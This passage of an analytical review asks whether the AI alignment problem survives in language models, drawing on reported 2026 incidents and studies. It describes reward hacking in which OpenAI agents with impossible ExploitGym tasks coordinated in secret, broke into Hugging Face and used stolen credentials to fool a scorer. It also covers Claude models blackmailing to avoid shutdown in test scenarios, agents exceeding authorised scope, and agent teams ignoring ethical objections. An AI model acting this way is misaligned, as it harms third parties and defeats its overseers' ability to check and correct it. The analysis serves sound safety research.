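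They were pessimistic partly because of a forecast about timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that were true, machines would learn to understand instructions too late for anyone to use that ability to make them safe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language skills so early.

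Barnett seems right about the history. Nobody had to finish the genie's list of conditions, because networks learned much of it from text. But Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, so even on this account, only part of the problem has disappeared.

### Good judgement and hard searching

A specification may also be less complete than it looks. Suppose Mickey Mouse has a language model rate each plan that the enchanted broom considers. The model gives a very low rating to plans that flood the workshop, so the broom stops when the cauldron is full.

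Now suppose the model makes a terrible mistake about one plan in 10,000, and gives full marks to something disastrous. If the broom considers ten plans, the chance that one of them is of this kind is about 0.1%. If it searches through 100,000, the chance is

1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

and the broom may well choose the disastrous plan, since nothing scores higher. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement. That is a fair standard for an assistant that considers a few ordinary options. A system that searches hard for high ratings needs a judge with far fewer mistakes, or some limit on how hard it searches.

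### Why understanding may not be enough

People can understand what someone wants without caring about it, so the case for a gap between the two does not depend on machines. A swindler, for example, has to understand very well what the victim wants. MIRI's research agenda gave the example of contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this does not make them disapprove of contraceptives.

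The way developers train a language model can create this gap. The model learns most of what it knows about people by predicting text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and an automatic scorer rewards any attempt that passes, including those that use methods the model could have described as cheating.

A small calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a cheat that the scorer catches loses 1. If the scorer catches a fraction *q* of cheats, and every other cheat passes, cheating earns on average:

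(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

Suppose a success or an undetected cheat scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a detected cheat scores −1. If an honest attempt succeeds 90% of the time, it scores 0.9 on average, and cheating scores higher only if the scorer catches fewer than 5% of cheats. If the task is impossible, an honest attempt scores 0, and cheating scores higher unless the scorer catches at least half. Training on impossible tasks is therefore especially likely to teach a model to cheat, however well it understands that nobody wants it to.

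### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It had not noticed that many tasks were impossible. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that for 30% to 40% of the targets, the specified weakness does not lead to the flag.

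Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did next. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

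The agents with impossible tasks were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to make a false success look genuine. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

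As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

### What the agents knew

Dennett's robot R1 lost its battery because it didn't know about a side effect. The agents in July were also mistaken, in their case about the scorer. If they had known the truth, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but they would also have handed in the false flags. Better information would probably have prevented the attack, but it would not have made the agents do what OpenAI wanted.

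The agents already had the information about what OpenAI wanted. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server", and that this did not include Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task.

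Some agents did act on their doubts. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another held a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do so because of the ethical risk, but went on using other stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents about it. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent obeyed.

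These scruples rarely changed what the agents did. During the main period of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. One noticed exposed credentials but reasoned that reporting them was not its task.

This counts against the hopeful reading of Mitchell's suggestion. The models had learned from human writing, and their reasoning contained recognisable human scruples, along with the excuse that everyone else was doing it. Training had given them values, but those values did not settle what they did.

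Some of the agents may not have known they were disobeying. Agents on the message board received assignments from other agents and may have taken them for instructions. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together in some settings. The evidence about what the agents knew comes from their written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced them, and the investigators closely checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for such evidence.

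Wijk and colleagues report other limits. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the other model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say they marked any important removals. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the main account of that comes from OpenAI.

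### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn its reward without doing the task as intended. It describes several cases from the training of the models involved:

- An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it, and received the reward.
- Another had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. This earned a reward too.

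Such probing became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the research model, as one would expect from the calculation about impossible tasks. Models also learned to share information through improvised channels, and the more serious forms of this sharing increased.

The impossible tasks then triggered these habits. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents with more time to think were also more likely to join in.

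OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In early experiments afterwards, the tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the standing instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

The two accounts differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most were more interested in how the scorer worked, since many already believed that their tasks had no solution. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. An agent could have both motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Either way, the agents were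 trying to get credit for work they had not done.

### Has the difficulty persisted?

The persistence test is easy to apply here because the framework has changed. Yudkowsky's genie and Soares's broom belonged to a framework in which programmers write down a goal and a machine pursues it literally. Language models take instructions in ordinary words and usually interpret them sensibly. If the old framework had caused the whole problem, the problem should have disappeared with this change.

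METR collected other cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far. It scores each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to hide this. Twenty-five cases involved some degree of both, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the record of what it had done, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

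METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Eighteen of the cases come from its own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and two from companies that wished to remain anonymous. METR chose only the most interesting cases from its own tests and only public cases that were described in enough detail, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often agents behave like this. The large number of cases from Anthropic is not evidence that its models behave worse, because a company that publishes more will supply more cases.

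*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases that are harder to interpret, in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that took those systems to be part of the simulation would have failed as R1 did, through a false belief about its situation.

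That excuse is weaker for a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames the company's own incidents and the institute's partly on poor operational security. It also faults the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

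Part of the difficulty has therefore returned in the new framework. Current models seldom misunderstand a wish as the genie did, but they sometimes understand it and do something else. A robot that reliably thinks of the bomb has solved the relevance problem Dennett posed, whereas an agent that reliably works out what people want still has to act accordingly.

The cost test also gives a clear result, because Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's cases suffered real break-ins. But as with the smell in Victorian London, a real harm doesn't show that people have found its cause. Better barriers round the agents would have prevented the damage, so someone could describe these cases as security failures. The best reason to look beyond security is the agents' written reasoning, which shows them looking for ways past the barriers to do something they had described as out of scope.

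### Training that carries over

Alignment research offers many smaller problems for the progress test. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and violating privacy, by training models and testing the results. It found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable.

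A model that scores better on a test of deception may have become more honest, or may only have learned to pass that test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish the two. It started from a known fault in older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where doing so could keep an AI from being shut down. One model wrote in its reasoning that this could count as blackmail, called it an ethical grey area, and argued for it anyway.

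The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
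| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude | 19% |

Showing the model the right action helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Explaining the reasons helped much more. The advice result is the most interesting because the model never had to resist a temptation in that training. It learned, for example, to tell a person why they should not falsify a record, and then behaved better when it was under pressure itself. It also did better on a broader set of checks, whereas training on scenarios like those in the test had not improved behaviour much elsewhere. In this case, at least, researchers narrowed the gap between what a model could explain and what it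 did.

Kutasov and colleagues traced the original fault to Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from other text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one sabotage scenario, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model had learned how a good assistant behaves from text about human values and how a villainous one behaves from novels, so more text about people doesn't determine which it will imitate.

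These results do not address the fault behind the Hugging Face attack. The researchers write that they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged this. They worked mainly with smaller and older models. They also say their tests cannot rule out situations in which a newer Claude would do serious harm.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a less encouraging summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over and some does not, but it suggests that nobody can yet choose, with much confidence, training that will carry over. Alignment researchers have made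 real progress, as researchers in the logic of action did after the Yale shooting problem, but they still lack a general method like Reiter's.

### A training fault or the predicted problem?

On a deflationary reading, the incidents are ordinary training faults. The models cheated because OpenAI gave them broken tasks and rewarded them for cheating. OpenAI can repair the tasks, improve the scorers and add the standing instructions that helped so much in its experiments. A proponent of this reading can also point out that the incidents barely resemble the old stories. The broom pursued one goal without limit, whereas some of the agents in July volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. One group that broke rules still refused to send an improper email.

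All of this may be true, but the incident is still an example of the problem people predicted. Soares argued that a system would pursue whatever its designers had actually made it pursue, which could differ from what they meant. Reward hacking is one way for that to happen. Calling it a familiar fault is little reassurance if it is familiar because it keeps coming back, and OpenAI itself writes that reward hacking exists in every current frontier language model.

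The hundredfold improvement also supports both readings. It shows that a simple remedy can work very well. But because the models had not changed, it also suggests that their good behavior depended heavily on somebody remembering to ask for it.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If these are ordinary faults, repairs should add up, and each generation of models should need fewer of them even as it takes on harder work. If they belong to the deeper problem, more capable models will keep finding ways to earn rewards that their developers did not foresee, and people will find those ways harder to spot. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses worry about the future, since this does not show that later models will be. The incidents of 2026 make that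 description of current models harder to defend, but they do not settle whether later ones will be aligned.

Future cases may be harder to judge. Investigators could distinguish the agents' disobedience from R1's ignorance because the agents wrote down so much of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic's researchers are working on ways to examine what happens inside a model. Until those methods are reliable, an agent that reasons silently could break the same rule and leave little evidence of whether it had understood the rule.

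## Is alignment really a problem of governance or ordinary engineering?

An account of the attack on Hugging Face can focus on the agents that broke the rules or on OpenAI, which set up the test. People who focus on OpenAI tend to see alignment as a governance problem about who decides what AI systems are for, who can inspect them, and who is responsible for the damage. Others think AI needs the same mix of engineering and regulation as earlier technologies.

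The governance and engineering views both replace the question of how to make a system act as intended with a different one. Brooks did something similar when he built robots that kept no model of the world, but the question of what is relevant returned when such robots had to change tasks. We can therefore ask what each view of alignment leaves out, and whether that returns too.

### Hiring someone you cannot watch

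Economists study a similar difficulty between people. A principal, such as a homeowner, hires an agent, such as a builder, who may want different things and knows more about the work. The philosopher LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats AI alignment as a problem of this kind. The homeowner may lack three kinds of information:

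- before hiring, the homeowner cannot tell a good builder from a bad one (adverse selection);
- during the work, the homeowner cannot see whether the builder puts insulation behind the plaster (moral hazard);
- afterwards, the homeowner may know that the insulation is missing but be unable to prove it to a court (non-verifiability).

A conflict of interest need not matter if the person paying has enough information. Suppose the job pays £1,000 and the insulation costs the builder £300. If the homeowner can see inside the wall and pays only for proper work, the builder earns £700 by being honest and nothing by cheating. If the homeowner instead opens up the wall only with probability *q*, a builder who cheats earns £1,000(1 − *q*) on average, so honesty pays better only if *q* is above 30%.

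Some of the economists' remedies also work for AI. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies them to firms that adopt language models. A firm can screen a model with test questions before choosing it, much as an employer screens applicants. The developer's published description of the model works as a signal, like an applicant's degree. Once the model is in use, the firm can monitor its answers.

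Pay is harder to carry over from employees to AI models. A finished model earns no wages, so a firm that catches it cheating has nothing to withhold. Developers do reward models during training, but according to OpenAI, its agents learned to cheat through those rewards.

Another difference, according to LaCroix, is that a builder has wishes of their own, whereas an AI system has no inherent values, only an objective people have programmed. This is only half right for current models. Developers write the rule that assigns rewards, but nobody directly programs the model's behavior, which comes from training.

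### Predictive policing on three axes

According to LaCroix, misalignment can arise along three axes:

- **objectives**: how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal really wants;
- **information**: how far people can observe, understand and check the system;
- **principals**: whose interests count when several groups have a stake in it.

The paper's main example is predictive policing, in which a program forecasts where crime will happen and the police send patrols there.

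On the objectives axis, the stated aim is to reduce crime. Nobody can measure crimes that have not happened yet, so the program learns from past arrests, which depend partly on where the police have been. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 arrests in A and 40 in B. Each week the program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded arrests, and the patrols make 50 arrests wherever they go. After ten weeks, A has 560 recorded arrests and B still has 40, so A seems to have 14 times as much crime. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues, which found that this runaway feedback can occur even if the police record crime accurately wherever they patrol.

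The information axis explains why nobody notices the mistake. The records don't show it because no officer was in B to see the crimes there. The residents of A cannot inspect the program, and the officers who use it may not know how it reached its forecast.

On the principals axis, the program may suit the company that sells it and a police department that wants a simple way to assign patrols. The residents of A suffer most of the harm and have the least power to correct it. LaCroix uses "shareholders" more broadly than usual, to mean the people who build, sell, use or regulate a system, and calls the people it affects "stakeholders".

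An improvement on one axis may do nothing for the others, or make them worse. The police could break the loop by replacing arrest records with a survey of victims, but residents might still object to how officers treat them. If residents get a say in the program's aims, the objective becomes harder to write. LaCroix concludes that design alone cannot solve alignment and that institutions must manage it continually, through measures such as audits, incident reports, public consultation and ways to contest decisions. A fair process for choosing the alignment target would help settle whose interests count, but the chosen objective could still be a bad measure of what people wanted.

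LaCroix also expects alignment to become harder as models become more general and affect more people. The paper contrasts such models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has one precise aim and few interested parties. The prediction is plausible for conflicts between principals, since a chatbot with a billion users serves more people whose wishes can conflict. It is less convincing for specifying objectives, because general language models are much better than earlier, narrower programs at working out what an instruction means.

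### Does the technical problem come back?

LaCroix keeps much of the original problem and says that the framework complements technical work. The framework drops the assumption that a system can be aligned without being aligned with anyone in particular. Dropping this assumption passes the presupposition test, because we lose nothing by saying "aligned with the police chief's instructions" instead of "aligned".

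LaCroix's stronger claim, that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance rather than engineering alone, is less well supported if it means that better institutions are the main thing missing. Suppose a city holds a fair consultation, agrees on what its policing program should do, and lets auditors inspect everything. Someone still has to build a program that does what the city agreed on. That may be manageable for a forecasting program, because engineers can change what it predicts.

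Alignment is harder to treat as a governance problem when the agent runs on a language model. OpenAI had the authority to set the rules for its own test, but its agents still looked for ways around them. There is no reason to think they would have obeyed the rules if a parliament had written them. By the persistence test, the technical difficulty remains within the governance framework.

Information alone would not fix this failure, even if it belongs on the information axis, where LaCroix places the problem of a system learning a different goal from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Developers who could read every goal in a network would know not to release a dangerous network, but they would still need a method for changing its goals.

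LaCroix also argues that for complex aims, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle. To measure the gap between the formal objective and the true one, we would have to write down the true one, and then we could use it to build a better system. This argument goes too far, because people can recognise some failures that they could not have specified in advance, though they will miss others. Investigators could tell that the attack on Hugging Face was not what OpenAI wanted, although nobody had a formula for everything OpenAI wanted.

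### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in 2025 that we treat AI as a "normal technology". On this view, as Großmann summarises it, people and institutions still mediate AI's effects on the world. For example, a program that recommends the wrong dose of a drug harms a patient only if a doctor prescribes that dose and a pharmacist hands it over. If each of them independently catches nine out of ten dangerous doses, only one in 100 reaches a patient. The hospital can then get some benefit from a program that nobody has shown to be aligned.

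This view keeps the concern about harm but no longer requires the system itself to be trustworthy. That works only if people check what the system does before it can cause harm. If the hospital saves money by connecting the program directly to a dispensing machine, nobody is there to stop a dangerous dose. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without a person approving each step. The system itself therefore needs to be trustworthy when people stop checking each step, as they do when they use AI agents for long tasks. A defender of this view can answer that institutions should refuse to delegate so much. That may be good advice, but it doesn't explain how to make agents trustworthy if people delegate to them anyway.

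Großmann agrees that institutions mediate the effects of AI, but replies that institutions also change in response to AI, which can create new risks. Many institutions rely on some things taking effort. Writing to a government agency about a planned regulation might take an evening, so most people don't. Suppose the agency has ten officials who can each read 50 comments a day. If a campaign group uses AI to write 50,000 comments overnight, the officials would need 100 days to read them. Every comment may be polite, lawful and exactly what the user asked for.

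### When every system does its job

Großmann's remaining claim is that solving alignment would not be enough to prevent serious harm. A simple traffic problem shows how this can happen. Suppose 200 drivers are going home. The main road always takes 15 minutes. A side street past a school takes five minutes when it is empty, plus one minute for every ten cars. Each driver has an AI assistant that picks the quickest route, so the assistants keep choosing the side street until it is no quicker than the main road:

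5 + *n*/10 = 15, so *n* = 100

Each assistant has done exactly what its driver wanted. But no driver gets home sooner than if everyone had taken the main road, and 100 cars have driven past the school.

Harmless help can also add up to harm in a single case. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who would normally give up on a target because its software is unfamiliar. An AI system explains how such software works, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each answer may be acceptable by itself, but together they make the attack possible.

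How much this damages the idea of alignment depends on the alignment target. The traffic example shows that aligning each assistant with its own user is not enough. Someone who wants AI aligned with the good of society would say that the assistants were misaligned all along, because they ignored the people at the school. Großmann answers that this only moves the problem, because "alignment does not compose", meaning that a whole may not be aligned even when all its parts are. If we align a group of systems, that group will interact with other groups, institutions and incentives, and we will have to ask the same question again.

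### Teams of agents

Großmann supports this with an experiment by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and a real lender had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending. Team members had roles such as research director or cost specialist and sent each other emails. The single agent received a list of the roles and had to imagine the discussion.

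The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, and false articles tended to get more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model scored the proposals for business value and for agreement with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The software's ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude.

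| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, and a refusal got full marks for ethics, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics difference on those tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also gave the teams lower marks, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

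The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, when a manager divided up the work, the instructions for each part often left out the ethical limits on the whole, and an agent working on financial projections did not consider those limits on its own. Second, agents failed to correct each other. Some raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In one news task, an agent that had designed a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

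These results support a weaker conclusion than "aligned agents can form a misaligned team". Großmann admits that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. An agent that stops writing to a colleague who objects to something unethical is arguably badly aligned itself. With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two of the three settings, which fits this interpretation. But in the news task, single agents and teams became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap remained.

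Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models, although one scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and the other had trouble formatting emails correctly. All these models are now old, but the experiment is still a good reason to test teams separately. The original problem remains, because better individual agents sometimes make better teams, and developers still need to know how to train them.

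### Control and legitimate aims

A defender of technical research can reply that institutions can govern only systems whose behaviour someone can shape. On nineteenth-century steamboats, crews sometimes held down the boiler's safety valve to go faster, and some boilers exploded. A law against this was useful because engineers already had a valve that released the pressure when left alone. Without such a valve, an inspector could have banned the boiler but not made it safe.

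In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), comes close to this reply. He writes that whether we lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Training a model and looking inside it are technical tasks, while a requirement to hold it back is governance. The comparison with boilers is limited, however, because a model, unlike a boiler, might recognise an inspector and behave well until the inspector leaves. Alignment is therefore not quite ordinary engineering.

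The counter-reply is that shaping a system's behaviour solves little if the people who shape it have bad aims. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) compares companies to misaligned AI systems that pursue profit at the expense of people. Purdue Pharma, for example, marketed the painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings that doctors received. An AI system that obeyed Purdue perfectly might have sold even more OxyContin. O'Reilly adds that directors and executives, who are supposed to restrain a company, often receive its shares as pay and so share its incentives. He expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the companies that own them.

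The persistence test therefore works in both directions. If institutions agree on good rules, engineers still have to build systems that follow them, and someone has to decide whom even a perfectly obedient system should obey. How much each part matters depends on the version of the problem. With predictive policing, most of the difficulty is in choosing legitimate aims and a fair measure of success. With an AI takeover, which almost everyone wants to prevent, more of the difficulty is technical.

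### What the companies did

Two announcements on 30 November 2026 show how leading AI companies treat the problem in practice. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. His main reasons, in the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were better security for the model's parameters and better alignment. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects that include alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research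 into making later models more capable.

Anthropic combined this technical work with proposals for governance. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and would limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI. Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) connects the two by arguing that slower progress in capabilities would give work on risk prevention time to keep up.

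OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which depends on the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub> that a model gives to the *N* tokens that actually come next in a text:

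perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model might give each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. A low perplexity shows that a model predicts text well, but not that it does what people want. The proposal therefore needs a separate way to show that the safeguards work, and finding one is partly the technical problem again. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that OpenAI does not say where to set it, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

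OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to preserve human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. This is close to Großmann's claim that alignment is not sufficient, but OpenAI draws a different lesson and wants to keep building more capable systems within limits.

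Neither company behaves as if governance could replace technical work, or as if technical work could replace governance. Lotz reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most capable models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and that both companies acknowledge that such delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. Their behaviour is some evidence of what they believe, particularly given that disadvantage. It is much weaker evidence that alignment has a solution, since people also spent money looking for the ether, which does not exist.

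A company can also benefit from appearing careful. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell, but Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they may be able to find out.
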